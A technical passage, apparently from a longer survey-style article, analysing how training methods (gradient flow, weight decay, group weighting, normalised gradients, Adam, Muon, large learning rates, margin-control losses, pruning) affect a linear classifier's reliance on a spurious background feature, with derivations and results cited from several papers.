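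At q = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the shape weight is 1.47 and the background weight is 1.10, so the ratio is 0.75. The classifier still follows the shape when the two features disagree, but it would follow the background if the background were 1.4 times as strong as in training. Making the shape more reliable lowers the ratio only slowly. At q = 0.999 the ratio is 0.32, and a ratio of 0.1 requires a shape that is wrong about once in 3.5 billion pictures.

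Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, derive a similar result for Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical formula that weights features by how well they separate the class averages relative to the spread within each class. In their model both features carry Gaussian noise of variance σ². In the notation used here, the ratio is

(2p − 1) σ² / (σ² + 4p(1 − p))

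This ratio is positive whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.9 it is 0.59 for σ² = 1, 0.17 for σ² = 0.1 and 0.02 for σ² = 0.01. It falls in proportion to the noise variance when the variance is small, and is zero when there is no noise.

Wrong labels have a very different effect from unreliable shapes. Suppose the shape always shows the true animal, but someone has mislabelled a share ε of the pictures at random. Once we know the shape, the background tells us nothing more about the recorded label. The equations for the two margins still separate at B = 1. Writing a for the margin, measured against the true label, of pictures whose background matches the animal, we get

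da/dt = 2p [(1 − ε) exp(−a) − ε exp(a)]

The other group follows the same equation with 1 − p in place of p. Both margins now approach the same finite value, ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε). The spurious weight is half their difference, so it goes to zero exponentially fast. With 1% of labels wrong and p = 0.9, the ratio is 0.007 at t = 100, compared with 0.26 when every label is right. This happens because the classifier cannot fit the mislabelled pictures, but it could if the input had many other coordinates.

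### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty, (λ/2)(w_inv² + w_sp²), to the loss. The penalised loss has a minimum at finite weights, where the pull of the penalty on each weight balances the push from the data. With B = 1 this means

λ w_inv = L

λ w_sp = L tanh(w* − w_sp)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives

w_sp / w_inv = tanh(w* − w_sp)

The spurious weight stays below w*, so the ratio is positive for every λ above zero. As λ shrinks, the spurious weight approaches w* and the ratio approaches zero. As λ grows, both weights shrink and the ratio rises towards 2p − 1, its value at the start of unpenalised training.

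The penalty has nearly the same effect on the ratio as stopping at time 1/λ:

| λ | Final ratio with weight decay, p = 0.9 | Ratio without it at t = 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.092 | 0.083 |

In this dataset, stronger weight decay makes the classifier rely more on the background relative to the shape, because the penalty limits the growth of the invariant weight.

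### When the minority is easier to classify

In the cases so far, the training data either had no minority or kept the weights finite. Under geometric skew, the shape separates the minority more easily than it separates the whole dataset. The weights can still grow without bound, but the skew changes the direction in which they grow.

For a small example, multiply each picture's features by its label, so that a correct classifier gives every point a positive output. Put the majority at (1, 1) and the minority at (a, −1), where the first number is the shape and a is larger than 1. The animals on the unusual background are then easier to recognise. The max-margin classifier must satisfy

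w_inv + w_sp ≥ 1

a w_inv − w_sp ≥ 1

For a between 1 and 3, the shortest solution meets both constraints exactly:

w_inv = 2/(a + 1),  w_sp = (a − 1)/(a + 1)

The ratio therefore tends to (a − 1)/2, whatever p is, so at a = 2 the limit is one half. Once a reaches 3, the minority constraint no longer matters, and the ratio stays at 1, as it would with no minority. If a is below 1, the minority is the harder group and the limit is negative. Grass then lowers the classifier's score for "cow", even though most cows in the training set stand on grass.

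Both weights now grow like ln t. The alignment rate still affects how the ratio approaches its limit, through the remainder term in Soudry and colleagues' theorem. With a = 2, the ratio at t = 10⁴ is about 0.56 for p = 0.9 and 0.79 for p = 0.99. Statistical skew therefore adds to the geometric skew at any finite time.

This example breaks one of the five conditions for an easy-to-learn task, because the shape depends on the background. A finite sample can produce the same geometry even when shape and background are independent. Suppose 1% of all animals are hard to recognise, with shape value 1, and the rest have shape value 2. In a thousand pictures at p = 0.99, the minority has ten members, and there is a 90% chance that none is hard. The majority almost certainly contains some hard ones. When the majority has hard animals and the minority has none, the max-margin classifier is the same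 as before, with a ratio of one half. At p = 0.9 the minority has a hundred members, and the chance that none is hard falls to 37%. The alignment rate therefore affects the max-margin classifier indirectly, by controlling how many minority pictures there are and so how likely they are to include a hard one.

Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into a theorem for any easy-to-learn task. Let V_all be the length of the shortest shape-only classifier that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and let V_min be the length of the shortest one that does so for the minority. Write κ for V_min/V_all. A small κ means a large geometric skew. The full statement, their Theorem 3, bounds the spurious part of the max-margin classifier by

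1 − 2√(κ + c²) ≤ B w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1,  with c = 1/(2B V_all)

The upper bound requires that the shortest classifier for the minority be no longer than the shortest one for the majority. The lower bound requires, roughly, that it be at most half as long. It also requires that the minority's classifier put no majority example on the wrong side, which makes little difference to the classifier's length in the paper's experiments.

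The lower bound comes from comparing two classifiers that fit the data. The first uses only the shape and has length V_all. The second doubles the minority's classifier, which gives minority examples a shape margin of 2 and majority examples at least 0, and then sets w_sp = 1/B. This adds 1 to every majority margin and subtracts 1 from every minority margin, so all margins are at least 1. The second classifier has length √(4V_min² + 1/B²), and the max-margin classifier can be no longer than that. If the background contributes only s < 1 to the majority margins, the shape must contribute at least 1 − s to every margin, which requires a length of at least (1 − s)V_all. When V_min is much smaller than V_all, s must therefore be close to 1.

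The proof gives a sharper bound than the theorem states, with κ² in place of κ. At κ = 0.1, with c negligible, the published bound is 0.37 and the sharper one is 0.80. The informal version of the theorem leaves out c, which can make it false when V_all is small. In the example above with a = 100, it gives a lower bound of 0.8 on w_sp, but the true value is 0.5.

When B w_sp is near 1, reversing the background subtracts about 2 from a margin that may be only 1. The classifier then fails even if the background is no stronger than in training.

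Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether real images have this geometry, using a linear classifier on their handwritten-digit task. They multiplied each image's pixels by a random matrix and set negative results to zero, which produced 50,000 features and made the data linearly separable. The length of the max-margin classifier grew as they increased the number of training images, up to 6,400. They found the same in two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They do not prove that the length must grow, but they suspect it does because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. Since the minority is much smaller than the whole training set, the observation implies a small κ.

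They then added a two-valued spurious feature of size 100, about a tenth of the length of the image's feature vector, and reversed it in every test image. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the training alignment rate rose from one half to 1. This classifier is the limit of training, so the failure would remain even if gradient descent ran forever.

### Fitting the minority through noise

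Irrelevant coordinates can also make the minority cheap to fit. Puli and colleagues study the four-point dataset with d − 2 extra inputs of pure Gaussian noise, each with variance 1:

x = (B z, y, δ)

Here z is the background, which equals the label y with probability p, and δ is the noise vector. The shape still determines the label, and the noise is independent of everything else. If we count the noise as part of the invariant features, this is an easy-to-learn task.

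In the experiment, a linear classifier was trained on 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and p = 0.9. The alignment rate at test was 0.1. The classifier got every training example right, and its training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes over the data. It classified about 90% of new majority pictures correctly but only about 30% of new minority pictures.

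Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to the max-margin classifier. Their Theorem 1 concerns a training set of n examples, of which k belong to the minority. It states that for some constants C₁, C₂ and N₀, the max-margin classifier satisfies B w_sp > w_inv with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) whenever

- n > N₀ and 0 < k < n/10
- d ≥ C₁ k ln(3n)
- B > C₂ √(d/k)

The background then contributes more to the output than the shape does. On a new minority picture, the two together give a negative margin, and the noise is equally likely to raise or lower it. Accuracy on that group is therefore at most one half.

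The proof constructs a classifier that ignores the shape. Its background weight classifies the majority correctly, and its noise weights are γ times the sum of the minority's noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. A minority example's own noise vector adds about γd to its margin, because that vector has squared length d. The noise weights change every other example's margin by a random amount of typical size γ√(kd). If d is much larger than k, these changes are small compared with γd, so the noise weights can correct the minority without causing errors on the majority.

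The background adds about 1 to majority margins and subtracts about 1 from minority margins, so the noise must add about 2 to minority margins. This requires γ ≈ 2/d. The whole shortcut classifier then has a squared length of about 4k/d + 1/B². Any classifier that relies at least as much on the shape as on the background has a squared length of at least roughly 1/(4 + d/(10k)), which is close to 10k/d when d is large. The shortcut classifier is therefore shorter if B is large enough that 1/B² is negligible.

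This explains how the failure can occur with fewer parameters than examples. Noise alone would have to fit all n examples, which is usually impossible when d is well below n. Once the background fits the majority, the noise has to fit only the remaining k examples. Puli and colleagues state this as a corollary for when d is below n and k is small enough relative to d.

However, the constants in the proof make the guarantee very weak. The proof's values make C₁ about 5.6 million. With a thousand examples, only one of them from the minority, the theorem requires more than 40 million inputs. The corollary starts to apply at about 110 million examples, with a minority share below one in a hundred million. The experiment is far outside this range. It had about 100 minority examples, so d/k was only 3. In the proof's construction, each minority example's margin rises by 2, but the random noise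 contribution would lower the margins of nearly 40 of the 900 majority examples by more than that.

We can estimate the max-margin classifier at ordinary sizes with Gordon's inequality, a standard tool for Gaussian data. Let r be the length of the noise weights, and let u be the margin that an example gets from shape and background together. When n and d are large, noise weights of length r can raise every margin to 1 only if

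the average of max(0, 1 − u − r g)² ≤ r² (d − 2)/n

where g is a standard normal variable. Minimising w_inv² + w_sp² + r² under this constraint gives the following approximate values for n = 1,000, d = 300 and B = 10:

| Minority examples | w_inv | B w_sp | Accuracy on new minority pictures | Noise inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 | about 100% | 256 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 82% | 164 |
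| 30 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 33% | 116 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 1.25 | under 1% | 52 |

The last column shows the number of noise inputs at which noise and background can separate the training set without the shape. Below that number, the max-margin classifier gives no weight to noise or background. The same rule determined the limit for many spurious features and a finite training set.

The estimate supports the theorem's main idea at realistic sizes. With 300 inputs and 1,000 examples, the background outweighs the shape once the minority falls below about 4%. But the estimate does not support the max-margin explanation of the experiment, because at p = 0.9 the max-margin classifier should almost ignore the background and get nearly every test picture right. The observed failure must therefore come from the course of training or the optimiser, not from the limit of gradient flow.

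The optimiser is a plausible cause. In a variant of the experiment with weight decay and 800 inputs, Puli and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately and need not approach the max-margin classifier. The best test accuracy was about 50%, with a penalty coefficient of 10⁻⁸, and larger penalties gave worse results than no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that when B is 10 and the total weight is limited, putting weight on the background and the noise reduces the loss more than putting it on the shape. The formula for weight decay in the four-point dataset is consistent with this, since a stronger penalty raises the ratio there too.

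### How much does overparameterisation matter?

A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size beyond that point raised the error on the worst-affected group, even as average error fell. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, for a model with 90 random features, which could not fit all the training data. Models large enough to fit all the data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. All these models were trained on a loss that gave extra weight to small groups.

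Synthetic data showed the same pattern. With 3,000 examples, a 90% majority and an invariant feature much noisier than the spurious one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. Increasing model size no longer did harm when Sagawa and colleagues either made the groups equally large or replaced the spurious feature with noise.

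They explain this as a preference for memorising as few examples as possible. In their linear model, as in the one with noise inputs above, a classifier can memorise an example by putting weight on that example's noise vector. A classifier that uses the background needs to memorise only the minority. One that uses a noisy shape must memorise the examples whose shape misleads it, which are a fixed fraction of all the examples. When the minority is small enough, the classifier that uses the background has fewer examples to memorise.

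Their theorem makes this precise when the minority has at least 100 examples but is at most one in 2,001 of the total. If the shape has noise variance of at least 1, the background has very little noise, and there are enough noise inputs, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. With no noise inputs and in the limit of infinite data, a classifier trained on the reweighted loss has a worst-group error below one quarter.

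Both accounts depend on the fact that memorising a small minority adds little to the weight norm. Puli and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues agree that upweighting the minority in the loss does not help in the limit.

The two settings differ in how long a weight vector the classifier needs to rely on the shape. In Sagawa and colleagues' setting, it needs a long one because the shape is noisy, and the most accurate classifier on the training distribution would use the background too. If we remove the noise from the shape, a shape-only classifier has squared length 1. At the largest minority share their theorem allows, memorising the minority would take a squared length of at least about 180, so the max-margin classifier would rely mainly on the shape. In Puli and colleagues' setting, the shape is already noiseless, and a shape-only classifier has squared length 1. The max-margin classifier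 favours the shortcut only if memorising the minority takes a squared length below 1, which requires noise vectors that are long compared with √k.

They also measure different things. The geometric-skew theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues guarantees a positive spurious weight. Puli and colleagues object that a model with a positive spurious weight can still have perfect test accuracy. The first row of the table above is an example. Their own criterion requires the background's contribution to exceed the shape's, which implies accuracy no better than chance on new minority pictures.

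For a perfect shape, the ratio settles above zero only if there are enough noise inputs for noise and background together to separate the training set. The required number depends strongly on p, so comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples is not enough to tell whether the ratio goes to zero. By the same approximation, noise alone can separate up to about two examples per noise input. Adding the background raises the limit to about four at p = 0.9 and nineteen at p = 0.99. With 300 noise inputs, the max-margin classifier therefore stops using the background at about 1,200 training examples when p = 0.9 and about 5,700 when p = 0.99.

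## Can other training methods remove the reliance on the spurious feature?

Several other training methods can remove the reliance on the spurious feature on the four-point dataset. Giving the two groups equal weight keeps the spurious weight at zero throughout training. Dividing the gradient by the loss makes the ratio of spurious to invariant weight fall quickly, and penalising large outputs sends the ratio to zero exponentially fast. When the max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature, the first two methods fail in the long run, and the third can fail as well.

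### Weighting the groups

Multiplying each minority example's loss by p/(1 − p) makes the effective alignment rate one half. At p = 0.9, one cow on sand then counts as much as nine cows on grass. The two groups' contributions to the spurious weight's gradient cancel when that weight is zero, so if it starts at zero it stays there, whatever the feature scale B. Too large a factor makes the spurious weight negative. With 20 in place of 9, it tends to −0.40 at B = 1, and grass counts slightly against the label "cow".

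Balancing also works when it starts late. If we switch to equal weights at t = 10⁴, with p = 0.9 and B = 1, the spurious weight halves within about 6,000 further units of time. After about 70,000, it has dropped from 1.10 to 0.10.

Fixed weights cannot change the limit, however. Multiplying exp(−margin) by a constant is the same as shifting the margin by a constant, and the margins grow without bound. Take the earlier example of geometric skew, with the majority at (1, 1) and the minority at (2, −1), where the ratio tends to one half for every p:

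| t | Ratio without weights, p = 0.9 | Ratio with equal group weights |
|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 10⁴ | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 10⁶ | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With equal weights the ratio starts at zero and rises, so longer training makes the classifier worse.

Byrd and Lipton saw the same fading in neural networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They varied the relative weight of two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The importance weights had a large effect early in training, but for most of these settings the result eventually became indistinguishable from unweighted training. Weight decay restored part of the effect, while dropout, another common regulariser, did not. The weight decay result makes sense if decay acts much like early stopping, as it does on the four points. Byrd and Lipton object that the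 effect of the importance weights then depends on an apparently unrelated setting, the strength of the decay. Xu, Ye and Ruan explain the fading through gradient descent's preference for large margins in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes findings that importance weights still matter when training stops after finitely many steps, through their effect on the margin and through how well they match the training distribution to the test distribution.

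Discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size can change the limit, because it changes which examples the max-margin classifier must satisfy. In the earlier example with a thousand pictures at p = 0.99, where 1% of animals were hard to recognise, there was a 90% chance that the majority had hard animals and the minority had none. If we keep only ten majority pictures to match the ten in the minority, that chance drops to about 9%. However, this discards 980 pictures, and Puli and colleagues warn that models overfit such small samples more easily.

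### Asking for a larger margin

Another way to change the limit is to multiply the output inside the loss. Kini and colleagues proposed this in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021). Their vector-scaling loss for an example in group g is

ω_g ln(1 + exp(−Δ_g y f(x) + ι_g))

Here ω_g is an ordinary loss weight, ι_g is an additive adjustment and Δ_g is a multiplicative one. In the exponential version of the loss, exp(ι_g) acts as another loss weight, so its effect fades during training in the same way as that of ω_g. The effect of Δ_g does not fade, because training tends to the shortest weight vector that gives group g a margin of at least 1/Δ_g. A smaller Δ_g therefore requires a larger margin.

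In the geometric skew example, we can make the limiting classifier ignore the background by requiring twice as much margin on the minority as on the majority. The constraints become w_inv + w_sp ≥ 1 and 2w_inv − w_sp ≥ 2, and the minimum-norm solution is (w_inv, w_sp) = (1, 0).

The right factor depends on the geometry of the data. In *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) study data where both features are noisy and there are far more input dimensions than examples. They set each Δ_g to within a factor of two of the group's share of the training set and choose the weights to match. If the core features carry at least as strong a signal as the spurious ones, and the signal strengths are suitable, the bound they prove on the worst-group error goes to zero as the model grows, for any degree of imbalance.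 They also prove that the error can stay above a positive level with only additive adjustments.

The same method gives a worse result on the four-point dataset. At p = 0.9 and B = 1, it requires nine times as much margin on the minority points as on the majority points. The shortest solution is then proportional to (5, −4), so the ratio of spurious to invariant weight tends to −0.8 instead of zero.

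### Taking larger steps as the loss falls

The ratio falls slowly because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. If we divide the gradient by the loss and write s for the new training time, the weights of the four points follow

dw_inv/ds = 1

dw_sp/ds = B tanh(w* − B w_sp)

The invariant weight now equals s. The weights follow the same path as before, but at a steady speed, so at B = 1 the ratio is close to w*/s once the spurious weight has levelled off. For p = 0.9, the ratio is 0.11 at s = 10 and 0.011 at s = 100. Ordinary gradient flow needs about 4.5 × 10⁴³ units of time to reach 0.011.

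This also removes the slowdown from additional spurious features. With 15 of them at p = 0.9, the classifier correctly classifies a picture with every spurious feature reversed once s reaches 16.5, instead of after 3 × 10¹⁰ units of ordinary time. An implementation should calculate the gradient and the loss together on a logarithmic scale, because the loss is too small for single precision once s exceeds about 100.

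Nacson and colleagues prove a convergence rate for discrete steps on any separable dataset. With exponential loss and a step size of 1/√(k + 1) at step k, the smallest margin divided by the length of the weight vector approaches its maximum at the rate ln k/√k. The rate for fixed steps without normalisation is 1/ln k. On the four points, the invariant weight after k steps is the sum of the step sizes, about 2√k, so 10,000 steps reduce the ratio of spurious to invariant weight to about 0.0055 at p = 0.9 and B = 1.

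They also tried normalised gradients on ordinary image benchmarks with no deliberately added spurious correlation. A two-layer network's test error on handwritten digits fell from 1.91% to 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, a larger network's error fell from 9.90% to 6.93%, still worse than the 4.45% that standard training achieved with momentum and weight decay.

Faster convergence helps only if the limit is good. In the geometric skew example, normalised gradients bring the ratio to within 0.01 of one half by s = 100, with or without group weights, so weighted training loses its early advantage sooner.

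### Adam and Muon

Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches a different max-margin classifier from gradient descent, the one that maximises the smallest margin when no weight may exceed 1 in size. For some step-size schedules, Adam converges in polynomial time, far sooner than gradient descent with fixed steps reaches its own limit.

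For the four points, the smallest margin is w_inv − B|w_sp|, which is largest at (1, 0), so Adam's limit also puts no weight on the background. We can see how it gets there with sign descent, a simplification of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so every weight moves at the same speed. At B = 1 the two weights grow together and their ratio stays at 1 until both reach w*. The spurious weight then stays near w* while the invariant weight keeps growing, so the ratio is again w*/s.

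With many spurious features, Adam's limit can be worse. If the spurious features alone can separate the training set, scaling up their weights raises every margin and doesn't increase Adam's norm until one of them reaches the cap. At least one spurious weight therefore ends up as large as the invariant weight. Gradient descent, which limits the total length of the weight vector, can leave the typical spurious weight at a fifth of the invariant one.

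This may explain why the experiment with noise inputs failed, if it used Adam. The experiment had 298 noise inputs, and about 256 are enough for noise and background to separate those thousand examples. Under Adam's norm, the weights on noise and background would grow up to the cap and could outweigh the shape.

In practice, Adam adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, the limit is again the ordinary max-margin classifier when this constant is fixed and positive. The constant also makes convergence logarithmically slow again. With a typical value of 10⁻⁸, the gradients on the four points fall below the constant once the invariant weight passes about 18. The ratio at p = 0.9 is about 0.06 at that point, and Adam then behaves like gradient descent with a fixed step size.

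The classifier Adam converges to also depends on the batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the ordinary max-margin classifier when it uses one example per step. Signum, a sign-based method with momentum, converges to the same classifier as full-batch Adam, whatever batch size Signum uses.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and sets all nonzero singular values of the update to 1, which gives every direction in the update equal strength. A linear classifier with one output has a weight matrix with a single row, so its update has only one singular value. Without momentum, Muon is therefore the same as normalised gradient descent on the four points, and it differs only in networks with larger matrices.

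Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested it on such a network in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel to each image at a position that depended on the digit. The pixel and the digit each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the network on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

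At the default brightness, stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit for longer than Muon did and reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. When pixel and digit disagreed, the final gradient-descent network more often followed the digit, while the Muon network more often followed the pixel. As the pixel became brighter, the advantage switched to Muon. The same switch appeared when 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. Dragutinović and colleagues explain that gradient descent learns the strongest feature first, which helps as long as that feature is the digit, whereas Muon learns all features at the same rate.

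A model with two linear weights shows this crossover if we use sign descent as a proxy for Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues note that the two methods follow the same equations in one simple kind of deep linear network. Suppose the spurious feature always matches the label. Under gradient flow, the ratio of spurious to invariant weight is B, so the spurious feature contributes B² times as much to the output as the invariant one. Under sign descent, the weights are equal, so it contributes B times as much. Gradient flow therefore relies on the spurious feature less than sign descent does when B is below 1, and more when B is above 1.

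### Large learning rates

As long as gradient descent follows the flow, a larger learning rate only means more training time per step. Steps too large to follow the flow can also reduce the reliance on the spurious feature. Take the four points with B = 2, p = 0.9 and logistic loss. With small steps, the classifier first gets every training example right when w_inv = 2w_sp, at a ratio of one half. With steps of size 10, the first step takes the weights to (5, 8), which gives the minority a margin of −11. The majority now has such a large margin that it adds little to the gradient, so the next steps depend mostly on the minority. After four steps the weights are about (7.7, 2.5), every example is right, and the ratio is 0.33.

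In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose essentially this mechanism for neural networks. Large learning rates make the outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong on minority examples, whose losses then dominate the gradient. They prove that if a network predicts from the spurious feature, scaling its outputs by k makes the ratio of minority loss to majority loss grow like k exp(αk) for some positive α.

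In most of their experiments they trained with a constant learning rate until the network got every training example right, with at least three random seeds, and increased the rate up to the point where training broke down. Accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation generally rose with the learning rate. These are the lowest and highest accuracies they found across learning rates:

| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Highest |
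|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| CelebA (worst group) | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

In Colored MNIST the spurious feature is the digit's colour, and in Double MNIST it is a second, brighter digit. In both datasets, 2.5% of training images belong to the minority.

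Tuning other settings often worked about as well as tuning the learning rate. For ResNet18 on Colored MNIST, the best accuracy was 92.2% from tuning the learning rate, 91.8% from focal loss (which emphasises difficult examples) and 89.7% from weight decay. Combining a high learning rate with weight decay gave 94.3%. On Double MNIST, weight decay alone did slightly better than the learning rate, at 97.1% against 96.4%. Weight decay helped on these datasets, but on the four-point dataset it raises the ratio of spurious to invariant weight.

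Puli and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that a high learning rate and strong weight decay stop the network from maximising its margins and so keep the margins similar. They inferred this from CelebA, where the choice of learning rate and weight decay changed standard training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, and the best model had similar losses, about 0.4, on the majority and minority groups. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST. The losses of the two groups were closer together at low learning rates, even though those networks were less robust, so similar margins cannot be the general explanation.

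### Making all margins equal

Puli and colleagues use a loss that directly encourages similar margins, rather than leaving them to arise as a by-product of training. On the four points, if both groups have the same margin, then w_inv + B w_sp = w_inv − B w_sp, so the spurious weight must be zero.

Their Theorem 2 extends this to the linear task with noise inputs. When there are fewer inputs than training examples, the only linear classifier with the same positive margin on every example puts all its weight on the shape. They state that this holds with probability 1, but it also requires at least one minority example. With a thousand examples at p = 0.9, the chance of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁶.

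A margin-control loss falls as the margin grows up to some threshold and rises beyond it. Puli and colleagues test four:

- The damped loss multiplies the output by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. With a temperature setting T, it is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the margin after damping.)
- The stitched loss follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin u and then mirrors it, so that it rises again.
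- The log penalty adds λ ln(1 + f(x)²) to the logistic loss.
- Spectral decoupling, a method from earlier work on gradient starvation, adds λ f(x)².

Penalising the squared output removes the reliance on the spurious feature, whereas penalising the squared weights does not. On the four points, the two margins can vary independently, so each margin m settles at the value that minimises exp(−m) + λm². This value is the same for both groups, whatever p is, so the spurious weight tends to zero. With λ = 0.01, p = 0.9 and B = 1, both margins tend to 2.86, and the ratio of spurious to invariant weight is about 0.05 at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 300. With weight decay at the same λ, the ratio settles at 0.27.

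The guarantee depends on every animal being equally easy to recognise. In the geometric skew example, equal margins require w_inv + w_sp = 2w_inv − w_sp, which again gives a ratio of one half. A linear classifier using only shape would give the minority twice the majority's margin, and the loss penalises that difference. A neural network could in principle turn shapes of different clarity into equal outputs. But with more parameters than examples, it could also equalise the margins by memorising the examples, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that more than one solution can then have equal margins.

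They compared the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The comparison includes two methods that first train an ordinary model to guess which examples belong to the minority. Just Train Twice (JTT) then gives those examples more weight in a second round of training, while Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) makes the internal representations of the guessed groups more similar. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, averaged over two random seeds. The first number in each cell is for settings tuned with group labels in the validation data, and the second is for settings tuned without them.

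| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
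| Stitched loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

All four margin-control losses beat standard training on every dataset. With group labels for tuning, the two-stage methods, JTT and CNC, did about as well as margin control on CivilComments. On CelebA, CNC still did about as well, but all four losses beat JTT. Without those labels, all four losses beat both two-stage methods everywhere. Small differences in the table are unreliable, because there were only two seeds and standard training on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. A pass over CelebA took 20 minutes with margin control, 80 with JTT and 180 with CNC.

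### Deleting the spurious weights

One could also train as usual and then prune the spurious weight, which deletes the connection so that the weight cannot return. If the weight were only set to zero, further training on the four points would bring it back.

It is hard to know which weights to delete. Late in training, with p = 0.9 and B = 1, deleting the spurious weight raises the loss on the original data by two thirds but lowers the loss on data with equal groups by 40%. A pruning method therefore needs data in which the minority counts for more.

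Debiased contrastive weight pruning, the method of Park and colleagues, obtains such data without group labels. It first trains a separate network with a loss that emphasises easy examples, so that this network learns the shortcut. The method treats the training examples this network gets wrong as the minority. It then takes an ordinarily trained main network, freezes its weights and learns a probability of keeping each one. The objective favours sparse networks and gives the presumed minority extra weight. It also includes a contrastive term, which draws together the representations of majority and minority examples with the same label. Finally, the method deletes every weight whose probability is one half or less and trains the rest further with the same extra weighting and contrastive term.

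When only 0.5% of the training images in Colored MNIST belonged to the minority, the method reached 93.41% accuracy on balanced test data, compared with 86.74% for the next best method and 62.36% for standard training. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 with the same minority share, it reached 35.90%, compared with 27.86% for the next best method. It had little advantage elsewhere. On Biased FFHQ, a dataset of faces, it classified 60.35% of minority images correctly, compared with 59.80% for a method that uses labels for the spurious feature. On Colored MNIST with a 5% minority, both of these methods reached 98.0%.

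Pruning accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate comparison on Colored MNIST with a 1% minority and a weaker baseline, Park and colleagues switched the parts on one at a time:

| Parts used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43.10% |
| Pruning | 50.29% |
| Extra weight on the presumed minority | 73.20% |
| Extra weight and contrastive term | 79.28% |
| Extra weight and pruning | 84.79% |
| All three | 87.96% |

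Extra weight on the presumed minority helped most, and pruning added another 9 to 12 percentage points. On CelebA, pruning raised worst-group accuracy from 67.85% to 79.30%. An older pruning method that learns its mask from the original data reached 60.98% on Colored MNIST with a 0.5% minority, slightly worse than no pruning. This is what one would expect from the calculation for the four data points.

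The presumed minority need not be very accurate. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with a 1% minority, 86% of the examples that Park and colleagues selected belonged to the minority. When they instead selected examples with an ordinary network stopped early, only 20% did, and the final model's accuracy fell from 41.56% to 36.21%, still above the best competing method's 34.62%.

### Which methods need group labels?

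Three of these methods need a group label for every training example: balancing the groups exactly, discarding majority examples, and the group version of the vector-scaling loss. The methods that don't need a label for every example are normalised gradients, a change of optimiser or learning rate, margin control, and debiased contrastive weight pruning.

However, most of these methods have settings to tune, and group labels help with tuning too. In the CelebA results above, tuning without group labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 15 points for standard training and 22 for JTT, compared with 6 for the best margin-control result. Park and colleagues chose their model for Biased FFHQ by its accuracy on balanced data, so their selection method requires someone to balance a dataset first.

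Puli and colleagues argue that ordinary validation accuracy can replace group labels when the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly, because only a model that relies mainly on that feature can reach the highest accuracy. This works if relying on the shortcut causes errors on typical minority pictures. It causes no errors on the four points with B = 1, so validation accuracy is 100% whether the ratio is 0.7 or 0.01.

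## Does the same thing happen in neural networks?

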